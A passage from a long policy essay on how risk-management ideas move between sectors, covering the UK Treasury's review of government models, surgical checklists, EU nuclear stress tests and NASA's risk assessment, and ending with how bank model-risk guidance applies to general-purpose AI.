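| Kind of thing | "quantitative method, system, or approach" | "usually a quantitative method, system or approach" |
| What it applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" |
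| What it does | "process input data into quantitative estimates" | "process input data into quantitative estimates" |
| Components | Input, processing and reporting | Inputs, processing and outputs |

The Treasury's and the American agencies' definitions of a model match for 23 words, from "quantitative method" to "quantitative estimates", except that the Treasury wrote "which" where the agencies had written "that". It is very unlikely that the two groups of officials arrived at this wording independently.

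The Treasury broadened the definition. Its version first calls a model a way of investigating "some aspect of the real world", and it adds the word "usually", which leaves room for models that are not quantitative. Banks have little use for climate models, but the environment department had dozens of scientific models.

The Treasury credited nobody for the definition, which had already appeared in December 2012 in the interim report, HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2012). By then the team had done desk research and held its first meetings. The final report thanks 24 outside organisations, including Bank of America Merrill Lynch, four large accountancy firms, and the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks. The wording shows that the Treasury borrowed the definition, but not how the Treasury came across it. Any of the 24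 organisations could have known SR 11-7, but somebody at the Treasury could also have found it online.

The evidence that British officials took "effective challenge" from American bank guidance is weaker. The Treasury called for a culture that "welcomes effective challenge", but the phrase is ordinary enough that officials could have used it without reading that guidance. The interim report uses it when describing departments' own guidance, almost all of which recommended review by someone outside the project team.

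The Treasury never defined effective challenge, but it addressed incentives, competence and influence, the bank supervisors' three conditions. It described one public body where poor checking affected promotions and a private company where it affected bonuses. It stressed that reviewers need experience to spot an implausible result. It also wanted analysts to be able to say "no" when they had too little time or data, or when others relied too heavily on a model.

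That last point partly reverses the direction of challenge. In a bank, validators mainly challenge the people who built the model. The Treasury also wanted this kind of review, but its "route for effective challenge" let analysts take strong concerns to a senior official, and those analysts might have built the model themselves. This would have been useful in a department where ministers want figures at short notice, but it would do less to catch mistakes the analysts had not noticed.

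The Treasury took its meaning of "validation" from a different source, ISO 9000, an international family of quality management standards. It therefore distinguished validation from verification, as medical device engineers do. It expected developers to do most of the verification and let users do the validation. British officials had therefore borrowed the banks' definition of a model without adopting SR 11-7's recommendation that validators be separate from the people who build or use the model.

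### Registers, owners and proportionate checks

The review concentrated on "business-critical" models. Departments decided which models qualified, based on how much a model drove major financial decisions, how essential it was to the department's plans, and whether an error could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. Departments and their agencies identified just under 500, down from an interim count of about 600 that the Treasury had warned was provisional.

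Macpherson made eight recommendations, which included three lasting practices:

- **A register.** The Treasury published a list of the models it had found. It suggested that each department's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending, "may wish to confirm" that an up-to-date public list existed.
- **A named senior owner.** One official should take responsibility for each model throughout its life and confirm that the checks were appropriate, that users understood the limitations, and that the outputs were being used properly. If the owner could not sign, nobody should use the model until the problem was fixed. A new use would need fresh confirmation.
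- **Proportionate checking.** A complex or novel model, or one that supported an important decision, should get more scrutiny. A model that was only one part of a broad body of evidence could get less.

The register resembles a bank's model inventory, but the role of model owner came from government project management, where a "senior responsible owner" was already responsible for a project's success. The rule on proportionate checking includes the factor that the FDA later called model influence. The Treasury set no fixed tiers for models that were not business-critical, and wrote that no "iron rule" could determine the right checks for every model.

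Departments began to publish lists of their models. The Ministry of Defence published *Business critical models* (2014), and the business department followed with a list of its main analytical models, in response to the recommendation on registers (BIS, 2015). The review also affected smaller bodies. In *Macpherson review*, Kitsawat (2015) told the audit committee of the health regulator Monitor what the recommendations meant for the regulator's models.

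### Departments mark their own work

In the summer of 2014 HM Treasury asked departments to rate their progress on a five-point scale from red to green. Nineteen organisations replied, and 74% of them had an average rating in the top two categories, according to the Treasury's 2015 progress report, *Review of quality assurance of government analytical models*.

The highest score was for having a plan for guidance and documentation, with 84% putting themselves in the top two categories. The lowest was for the senior owner, at 53%. Nearly every organisation had appointed owners, but some owners were not satisfied that their models had been checked properly.

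The energy department also began scoring each model from 0% to 100% on its documentation, structure, verification, validation, and data and assumptions. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, assigned a specialist to review its models of business taxes. The review found errors in how one important model used data, so the team had to rewrite it. This is better evidence than a green rating because the review changed a model.

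HM Treasury published *The Aqua Book* (2015) alongside the progress report. A working group from several departments wrote it to help officials commission, carry out and check analysis. Macpherson's foreword calls its contents "a sensible, achievable set of principles". Like SR 11-7, it was guidance, but no examiners would check whether officials followed it.

### The 2022 audit

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, examined the results of the Macpherson review nine years later in *Financial modelling in government* (2022). The NAO collected evidence in several ways, which affects how much each finding can be relied on.

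| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Departments had 962 business-critical models on their registers | Survey of 17 departments, all of which replied |
| They used at least six definitions of "business-critical" | The same survey |
| Nine departments had published a register since 2013, and four had updated theirs since January 2017 | The same survey |
| The public could find no information on 45 of 75 models | A search for every fourth model on four departments' registers |
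| Reviewers usually worked in the same team as the modeller | 12 case studies in those four departments |
| Two models contained errors of £800 million and £45 million | Audit of one department's 2020–21 accounts |

The count of 962 models is almost double the 2013 figure, but the two can't be compared directly because the later count leaves out agencies that the earlier one included, and departments drew the line for "business-critical" in different places. The Ministry of Defence's count, for example, rose from roughly 55 to 189, but some of the additional models may have already existed in 2013.

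Having six definitions does less harm than it might seem. Fourteen departments used all three of Macpherson's criteria, and nine of these added details such as a spending threshold. A department that runs prisons and one that promotes exports could reasonably choose different thresholds. However, the different definitions mean that nobody can compare the registers or add them up with much confidence.

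All 17 departments had an internal register, so they had adopted the inventory. Some kept it up to date. The education department's analysts changed theirs almost as soon as a model changed, and the business department updated every entry at least quarterly. Most departments failed to publish their registers, even though transparency "should be the norm" under Treasury rules.

Auditors searched for public information on 75 business-critical models, all from HMRC and the business, education, and work and pensions departments. They found published outputs for 24 of the models, a description of uncertainties for four, and no model published in full. The sample suggests that the public could find nothing on between 50% and 70% of the four departments' business-critical models.

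The case studies give the clearest evidence on reviewers' independence. All the second reviewers in the work and pensions department, and most of those at HMRC and the education department, worked in the same team as the model's analysts. Some had no part in developing or running the model they reviewed, but in other cases nobody had separated that work from reviewing. The NAO chose these models because departments used them for financial planning, so the findings may not apply to scientific models, which had the most outside review in 2013.

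Officials had approved all the case-study models for use, but some did not meet their own department's standards. Some had no plan for checking them, and some had only one fully trained analyst. This is decoupling as Meyer and Rowan described it, because officials had approved the models even though some of the work that approval was meant to confirm was missing.

The £800 million and £45 million errors were in models that supplied estimates for a department's accounts. Colleagues in the modelling teams had reviewed the calculations, but nobody independent had. The department corrected both errors before it published the accounts. The National Audit Office wrote that an independent review "could have" found them earlier. That wording is fair because outside reviewers also miss things, but in both cases the first people from outside the team to check the calculations found the error.

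The COVID-19 pandemic had already tested some of the same practices. In 2013 Macpherson's team had presented the health department's pandemic model as an example of thorough checking, with outside experts, published results and parallel models. In June 2020 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned scientists whose models had informed the response to COVID-19. One said his team had compared its model's prediction with a survey figure for antibodies that the government's chief scientific adviser had just announced. Both were about 6%. The model had not used the survey data, so the comparison was a genuine test, though of only one number.

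Another scientist told the committee that the government had mostly asked about measures for the whole population, and that the models left out the shielding of vulnerable people. If so, the modellers could answer the questions they were given but had little influence over what they were asked. The hearing is weaker evidence than the audit because the witnesses, many of them from universities, were describing their own experience.

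### The revised Aqua Book

Auditors also found that nobody was clearly in charge. The Treasury had published the Aqua Book but did not consider itself responsible for maintaining it, and the working group that wrote it said it lacked the capacity to do so. The Analysis Function, a network set up in 2017 to support government analysts, had a budget of £1.3 million a year and knew little about how departments checked their models. It had asked for £4.9 million, but the Treasury never reviewed the bid because the pandemic had changed that year's spending plans.

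The government has since dealt with part of this. In July 2025 the Government Analysis Function published a new edition of *The AQuA Book* (2025), the first revision in ten years according to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025). A cross-government working group now owns the book. A draft of the new edition was meant for anyone who commissions, uses, produces or checks analysis. A draft list of further reading, the Government Analysis Function's *Resources*, included guidance on AI assurance.

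The book also has more formal support than it did in 2015. Under the government's standard for analysis (Government Analysis Function, 2021; last updated August 2025), departments should follow the Aqua Book's detailed guidance. Departments can rate themselves with the *Quality assurance maturity model* (2025). It covers any analytical method and anyone who does analysis for the government, including people who are not analysts, so it would apply to an official who builds a forecast with a machine-learning tool.

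The 2022 audit came too early to show whether these changes work. The National Audit Office has since updated its *Framework to review models* (2016), which lists poor data, unrealistic assumptions and inadequate testing among the weaknesses auditors still find. The new maturity model relies on self-assessment, as the Treasury's 2014 survey did.

### Would a supervisor have helped?

Concepts survived best when a department could adopt them by writing something down or appointing someone. Registers exist everywhere, as do criteria for deciding which models matter most. Independent review spread much less, because it requires scarce staff and can delay a decision that a minister wants. This pattern roughly fits Kahn-Freund's argument about power.

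British government models have no supervisor equivalent to a bank examiner, who can ask for a model's validation report. The Treasury receives estimates from departments' models whenever it sets budgets, but it does not routinely see the models, and it runs its own parallel model only in some high-risk areas. In 2022 it did not know how far departments were following the standards.

The business department offers a rough comparison because it acts as a kind of supervisor for the public bodies it funds. It relied on the energy regulator Ofgem to estimate overpayments in a renewable heating scheme, did not review the estimate, and was unaware of weaknesses in the sample and assumptions. Later it was responsible for COVID-19 loan guarantees, on which the state-owned British Business Bank expected losses of about £20 billion. The department told the bank how much checking it expected and had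 the Government Actuary's Department audit the model. It had a stronger reason to be careful because the loans involved far more money, but the case shows that a body responsible for the money can demand and get an independent check.

Other evidence weighs against blaming the lack of a supervisor. Departments without one still differed in how they checked their models. The business department expected its business-critical models to score at least 90% and had a network of independent reviewers, and HMRC had a team that reviewed a few important models each year. Officials elsewhere blamed shortages of skilled reviewers, time and documentation, which an inspector could criticise but not fix. JPMorgan had both a supervisor and a separate review group when it approved its faulty risk model in 2012.

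There is also no equivalent audit of banks. Examiners' findings on individual banks are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a sample of bank models would have looked better than the NAO's 12 case studies. Bank supervisors have never asked banks to publish their model inventories. The British government added public registers, which might have made up for some of the missing supervision by letting outsiders ask questions, but departments were free to let them lapse and most did.

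The lack of a supervisor therefore explains the neglected public registers fairly well, but it only partly explains the absence of independent review and hardly explains the shortage of reviewers. American banks may soon provide a better test. The Federal Reserve and OCC have promised not to criticise non-compliance with SR 26-2, which brings the banks closer to the British arrangement, although examiners can still look at their models.

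The Treasury could do some of a supervisor's work without creating a new agency. When departments ask for money, it already expects them to follow its Green Book, which explains how to appraise a project. In 2022 it had no such requirement for the Aqua Book. The National Audit Office recommended that the Treasury make sure departments had checked the model outputs that the Treasury relies on. If the Treasury refused to accept a figure from a business-critical model until someone outside the modelling team had reviewed it, a department in a hurry would have a reason to arrange the review.

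## Surgical checklists, nuclear stress tests and risk assessment in spaceflight

The British review of government models left good records of what officials wrote, but little evidence of whether their decisions improved. The effects of three other transfers between sectors are easier to trace. Surgeons took the checklist from aviation, European governments applied the banking term "stress test" to reactors, and NASA took probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power.

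### The checklist in surgery

In October 1935, the prototype of the B-17 bomber crashed on take-off because its crew had not released a lock on the controls. Army pilots responded by writing short lists of steps to confirm before each stage of a flight. Checklists are now part of every airline's operating procedures, and crews rehearse them in simulators.

By the 2000s, patient safety bodies in the United States and Britain were promoting several tools from aviation, including checklists and crew resource management (Lewis et al., 2011). The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The operating team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, and confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, any allergies and the sponge count.

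Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They recorded deaths and major complications in hospital for up to 30 days after surgery, then introduced the checklist and recorded the same outcomes for a new group of patients. Each hospital had a local project leader, support from its managers and a full-time data collector. Staff also learned where their baseline results were weak.

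Ontario provided a much larger test when it required hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital adopted a checklist and one starting three months after.

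| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both falls were statistically significant in the eight-hospital study, but neither was in Ontario. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it doesn't show that the checklist was useless, but it is hard to reconcile with the near-halving of deaths in the earlier study.

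### Why the mandate had so little effect

One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, wrote in an editorial that "gaming is universal" and that somebody will tick the boxes if a rule requires it (quoted in *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*).

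Observers in other countries have also seen surgical teams skip parts of the checklist. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) covered 294 observed operations in five British hospitals where the checklist was mandatory. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of operations but the final pause in only 9%. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) compared teams' records with video recordings at a single hospital. The teams had recorded 95.5% of the items as complete, but the videos showed that they had completed 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the pause.

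Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped to develop the checklist, argued in *When checklists work and when they don’t* that the Ontario study included too many low-risk procedures, such as eye surgery, to detect a modest fall in deaths, and that three months was too soon to look for one. He also criticised the province for a weak programme with no team training. That criticism is a little harsh, since 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme, though nobody required formal team training.

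The Ontario researchers thought their critics had overlooked a simpler possibility, that early studies had exaggerated the benefit. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) pointed out that the reported effect was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's parts, and that North American hospitals had followed many of the steps for years. Before-and-after studies can also mislead if they count only the patients whose teams completed the checklist, because teams may skip it in emergencies.

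One hospital in the 2009 study gives this argument some support. It completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after it adopted the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The tracked steps can't explain the fall, but better teamwork might. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, a possibility that Haynes and colleagues acknowledged.

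Later studies mostly favour the checklist, though its effect on deaths is smaller or less certain. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) has the strongest design. The researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in Norway in random order, so that specialties still waiting for it served as controls. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% where teams completed the whole checklist. The fall was only slightly smaller when the researchers included operations where teams had skipped some or all of it, which answers part of the Ontario team's criticism. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could have been chance.

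In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary surgical checklist programme. Their death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at 44 other hospitals rose slightly, according to *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017). The 14 hospitals chose to join the programme and completed it, so they may have been improving in other ways too.

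Scotland made the checklist compulsory, as Ontario did, but put much more work into introducing it. Local clinicians led the introduction, staff received training, and operating theatres displayed charts of how often each one used the list. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation from 2000 to 2014 in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*. Mortality had been almost flat until 2007. By 2014 it was 0.46%, compared with the 0.72% the earlier trend would have produced, and patients who had no operation saw no such improvement. However, the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, and two of the people who developed it, Haynes and Gawande, co-wrote the paper.

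Checklist programmes can fail even with support. Becker's ASC Review's *Checklists may not help improve surgical outcomes, study finds* reports on a study of 64,891 patients at 14 Michigan hospitals, where a checklist-based programme called Keystone Surgery made no measurable difference. The checklist probably still prevents some complications when teams use it properly, but requiring hospitals to report its use does not ensure proper use.

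Hospitals also adopted the checklist from aviation without all the procedures and testing that support it there, which are harder to copy than the list itself. *Back to basics* (2015), an article on checklists in both industries, warns that the assumptions behind an idea may be "lost or diluted" when it changes industry. Airline crews work to standard procedures and know that an instructor will test them on the checklist, whereas a surgical team may have formed that morning, and its senior member may consider pausing for it a waste of time.

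### The stress test in nuclear power

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out the power for its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. Two weeks later, the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government, called for all the EU's nuclear plants to be reviewed through "stress tests" (ASN, 2011).

Engineers had used the phrase "stress test" long before bankers did, so the wording alone does not prove that nuclear regulators borrowed the idea from finance. But bank stress tests had been in the news since 2009, and the EU was running one that spring. Each of 90 banks calculated whether it would keep core capital of at least 5% of its risk-weighted assets through a severe recession. National supervisors and the European Banking Authority checked the results, which showed eight banks falling below 5%.

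The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) defined the nuclear version differently, as a targeted reassessment of plants' safety margins. Operators examined earthquakes, floods and extreme weather; the loss of electrical power or of the final means of removing heat, whatever the cause; and the plant's ability to manage a severe accident.

Suppose a plant is licensed for floods of up to five metres, and its emergency generators stand at five and a half. The plant passes under the ordinary licensing rules. In a stress test, the operator raises the hypothetical water level until something essential fails. At five and a half metres, the plant loses its generators and has eight hours before the fuel overheats. Engineers call such a point a "cliff edge". The operator can then ask what it would cost to seal the generator room to seven metres.

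| | EU bank stress test, 2011 | EU nuclear stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Recession assumptions set centrally | Each site's own natural hazards, plus loss of power and cooling |
| Result | A capital ratio | Margins, cliff edges and weaknesses |
| Pass mark | 5% core capital | None |
| First calculation | The banks | The plant operators |
| Checks | National supervisors and the European Banking Authority | National regulators, then experts from other countries |
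| Remedy | Raise capital | Upgrade the plant |

The nuclear tests more closely resemble what bankers call a reverse stress test, in which a bank assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. Because the nuclear tests had no pass mark, the public could not easily tell a good plant from a bad one. But a pass mark can also mislead, as when the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the 2011 bank test and needed a government rescue three months later.

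Governments disagreed about what the nuclear stress tests should cover. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* (2011) reported that national regulators had refused to include terrorism. On the same day, EUbusiness (2011) wrote that the tests would cover aircraft crashes and terrorist attacks. Both accounts had some basis, because the safety tests covered a loss of power from any cause, including an attack, while a separate group dealt with preventing attacks.

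Peer review was the most unusual part of the nuclear stress tests. After national regulators had checked the operators' work, experts from other countries, including some without nuclear plants, reviewed the national reports for problems the regulators had missed, according to EUbusiness. Bank supervisors did not normally open their work to foreign colleagues in this way. However, participation was voluntary, the reviewers could not order anything, and the European Commission stressed that legal responsibility for nuclear safety remained with national authorities.

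The test results, published in October 2012 for 145 reactors, showed that many needed safety improvements, though no regulator closed a plant because of the tests. At 81 reactors, the equipment for fighting a severe accident was not stored where it would survive general devastation. Thirty-two reactors lacked filtered vents, which let operators release pressure from the reactor building while trapping most of the radioactive material. Seismic instruments needed to be installed or improved at 121 reactors.

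National regulators then ordered upgrades. In France, ASN required a "hardened core" of equipment that would survive events more severe than those the plant was originally designed for. The operator, EDF, built an extra emergency generator in a protected building for each reactor, finishing about two years after the original deadline. It also set up a rapid response force that can bring pumps and generators to a plant in an emergency. In 2014 the EU amended its nuclear safety law to require peer reviews on a chosen topic at least every six years. Regulators have since reviewed plant ageing and fire protection.

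It is less clear how much of this the stress tests caused. American regulators never adopted the term, but in March 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to obtain portable pumps and generators. Fukushima would probably have led to similar upgrades in Europe whatever the exercise was called. The tests are more likely to have added the peer reviews, because no comparable exercise had covered all the EU's reactors before. The upgrades also do not show how safe the plants now are. A study for Greens/EFA (2011), a group in the European Parliament, had warned that it would be a "great misunderstanding" to think a stress test could make a plant safe.

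### Probabilistic risk assessment

A stress test shows how a plant would fail, but not how likely the failure is. Probabilistic risk assessment, which some nuclear operators use to sort plant components, estimates that likelihood by combining the chances of component failures. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, then draw a tree whose branches show each safeguard working or failing. For each safeguard, they work backwards through a "fault tree" to find which combinations of broken parts and human errors would disable it.

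accident frequency = frequency of the starting event × chance that every safeguard fails

Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years, and has two emergency generators that each fail to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500, so the plant loses all power once in 25,000 years. Now suppose a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, also stops both generators one time in 500. The plant then loses all power about once in 4,200 years. An analyst who left out the shared cause would underestimate the risk by a factor of six.

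Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, so part of the method began in aerospace. The first full application to nuclear power was the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed for the NRC in 1975. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They also found that small leaks, equipment faults and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe ruptures that had preoccupied regulators.

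Critics disputed the study's numbers. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method in 1978 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation, and half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified broadly this kind of accident as important. One accident could not confirm their frequency estimate, but it persuaded many people in the industry that the method could identify the kinds of failure that needed attention.

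### NASA's reluctance

NASA had tried such calculations earlier and disliked the results. During the Apollo programme, General Electric put the chance of landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it home at under 5%. NASA's administrator thought such numbers could do irreparable harm, as Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989. NASA then attempted seven landings, succeeded in six and brought all seven crews home. This record gave its managers some reason to distrust the method, at least with the data of the time.

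NASA relied on lists of what could fail and how bad each failure would be, without probabilities. By the time the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA had classed the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets as items whose failure could destroy the vehicle. But it had classed hundreds of other parts the same way, and the list did not show which of them was likely to fail on a cold morning.

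The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found people at NASA working with estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand. Some of the estimates below are for the boosters alone and others are for the whole shuttle, but this cannot explain such a large gap.

| Source | Chance of failure per launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | Engineering judgement |
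| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | Experience with the shuttle |
| A range safety officer | 1 in 25 for past solid rockets, perhaps 1 in 100 with special care | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights |
| NASA's retrospective analysis, 2011 | About 1 in 10 for the early flights | Probabilistic risk assessment, with hindsight |
| Actual losses, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135 | Flight record |

If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 22%. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. Managers could have noticed the problem sooner, without an elaborate model, by comparing their figure of 1 in 100,000 with the record of other rockets.

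In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from earlier flights to estimate that the seals had at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at the launch temperature of 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. They knew which part to study, but so did the engineers who had argued against launching the night before. Those engineers had no such estimate to give their managers, and a modest analysis might have supplied one.

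In 1988 a National Research Council committee urged NASA to adopt probabilistic risk assessment. The agency began with trial studies and brought in specialists with nuclear experience. A 1995 study estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 131 per flight. NASA published its own guide to the method in 2002.

NASA adopted the method but did not always act on its results. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles for NASA. They found that about 15% of the tiles carried about 85% of the risk, and identified insulation falling from the fuel tank and boosters as a hazard. In 2003 a piece of foam from the tank broke a panel on Columbia's wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. The study had not predicted that exact failure, because the panel was not a tile, but NASA had seen foam strikes on many flights and had come to treat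 them as a maintenance problem. NASA later issued its standard for models and simulations in response to the accident.

### Four candidate conditions

These cases suggest four conditions for a successful transfer. The borrowed concept should apply to a unit that the new regulator already controls, such as a plant. It should also have people who can do the work, someone who can enforce it, and feedback that reveals failures. Three cases with known outcomes cannot prove that these conditions are right, but they can help show where the list is weak.

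| Condition | Surgical checklist | Nuclear stress tests | Risk assessment at NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching unit | Partly: teams use it, but ministries oversee hospitals | Yes: a plant | Yes: one engineered system |
| People able to do the work | Mostly | Yes | At first only outside specialists, with little flight data |
| Enforcement | In Ontario, of reporting only | Yes, by national regulators | No outside regulator |
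| Feedback from failures | Weak in Ontario, stronger in Scotland | Mostly from Fukushima | Available, but often discounted |
| Outcome | Mixed | Plants upgraded; effect on accidents unknown | Adopted late and used unevenly |

The stress tests were easy to adopt because they assessed nuclear plants, and each plant already had an operator, a licence and a regulator who knew it. The unit of analysis still needed some adjustment, because safety analyses had usually treated reactors one at a time and Fukushima had lost several together. The match between method and regulator was poorer in surgery, since Ontario's ministry could count a hospital's completed checklists but could not see what happened in its operating rooms. Scotland's government also worked through hospitals, yet surgical deaths fell there. A good match does not guarantee adoption either, since risk assessment suits a shuttle about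 as well as a reactor and NASA still avoided it for some 20 years.

**People able to do the work** mattered most for risk assessment, which needs trained analysts and data on how often parts fail. Similar reactors produce such data every year, while NASA had a handful of shuttles and kept modifying them. The stress tests could draw on engineers who had spent their careers on plant safety. The checklist takes less technical skill, and hospitals in the 2009 study introduced it within a month. Michigan's hospitals had capable staff and a structured programme but still saw no benefit. Capable staff may therefore be necessary for a difficult method, but having them is a poor guide to whether people will use a simple one.

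**Enforcement** has the most counterexamples as a condition for success. Ontario's checklist mandate had no clear result, while the eight hospitals in the 2009 study and the 14 in South Carolina took part voluntarily and improved. No outside regulator made NASA adopt risk assessment, though it was under heavy political pressure after Challenger. The stress tests did depend on enforcement, because peer reviewers could only recommend upgrades and national regulators had to order them. The difference probably lies in what the regulator enforces. ASN could check whether EDF had built a generator, whereas Ontario's ministry received a compliance percentage that a hospital could raise without changing how it performed surgery.

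**Feedback from failures** helped Scottish theatres, where staff could see how often they skipped the checklist. These lapses happen every week, so staff did not have to wait for deaths, which are rare and have many causes. Nuclear regulators have even fewer accidents to learn from. The stress tests are a partial counterexample to this condition, because Europe's plants changed after a failure on another continent. NASA is a more troubling counterexample. Shuttles came back with damaged booster seals and, in later years, with damage from foam. Managers took each safe landing as evidence that the damage was acceptable, so the feedback that should have warned them made them more confident.

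## Applying the four concepts to general-purpose AI

Regulators of general-purpose AI have no obvious unit to control comparable to a plant or a device. A developer trains a base model, software companies build it into hundreds of products, and their customers use those products in ways that the developer and the software companies may not know about. Bank supervisors, however, devised their four concepts for models that a bank builds or buys for a stated purpose.

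Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, list four differences between general-purpose AI and AI built for one task:

- It can do so many things that rules about the model itself tend to miss where harm arises.
- It is hard to evaluate, because there is no single task to test it on.
- It raises legal questions that task-specific AI rarely did, such as who holds the rights to a generated story, and these need different experts.
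- Many companies have a hand in the finished product, so it is hard to say who is responsible for a failure.

### The AI exclusion in SR 26-2

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending payments. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies explain that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The explanation has some merit. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, and detailed advice about today's language models would be out of date much sooner. But SR 26-2 contains little detailed advice, and models that change quickly need checking more often.

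The agencies may have meant the exclusion to be temporary. When the OCC (2026) announced the guidance, it wrote that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. More than seven months later, they do not appear to have issued it.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI in September 2026. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. A week after that report, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026),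 a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argued that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

By October, regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks in banking, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued its framework for examiners, which it describes as "more applicable" to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. The framework covers 16 topics, including permitted uses, vendors and testing. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new expectations for banks, so examiners can use it to ask questions but cannot fault a bank merely for departing from it.

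Neither document requires banks to assess the aggregate risk of generative AI. SR 26-2 recommends assessing aggregate risk but excludes generative AI. The OCC framework covers generative AI, but the OCC says the framework does not imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's internal reports may include concentrations. Still, a bank that relies on one language model for 40 different tasks has little regulatory reason to add up the risk across them.

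### One update, four users

Suppose a developer sells access to a base model, and four organisations use it through products from four software companies. The developer then releases a new version that writes shorter, clearer summaries. Nobody notices that the new version also leaves out table footnotes more often, in 1% of the documents that have them, up from 0.1%.

| User | What the model does | A footnote it might leave out |
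|---|---|---|
| Bank | Summarises the accounts of firms that want loans | The firm has guaranteed another company's debts |
| Hospital | Summarises patients' records for doctors | Halve the dose if the kidneys are weak |
| Airline maintenance shop | Finds instructions in repair manuals | Modified engines need a different bolt torque |
| Nuclear plant | Sorts staff reports of faults by urgency | The backup pump has the same fault |

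The bank does not have to tell its supervisor about the update. An examiner might learn of it at the next examination, if the bank knows about it. The OCC framework suggests that a bank reassess a system after a material change, which depends on the vendor telling the bank about the change. In September, the OCC (2026) proposed new guidance on third-party risk, which would be a good place to recommend that contracts require vendors to notify banks of material changes.

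The FDA would probably not hear of the update either, because software that only summarises records may not be a medical device. If it is one, the manufacturer must decide whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which it cannot do if it doesn't know about the change. If the change could have such an effect, the manufacturer must normally get clearance before selling the changed device.

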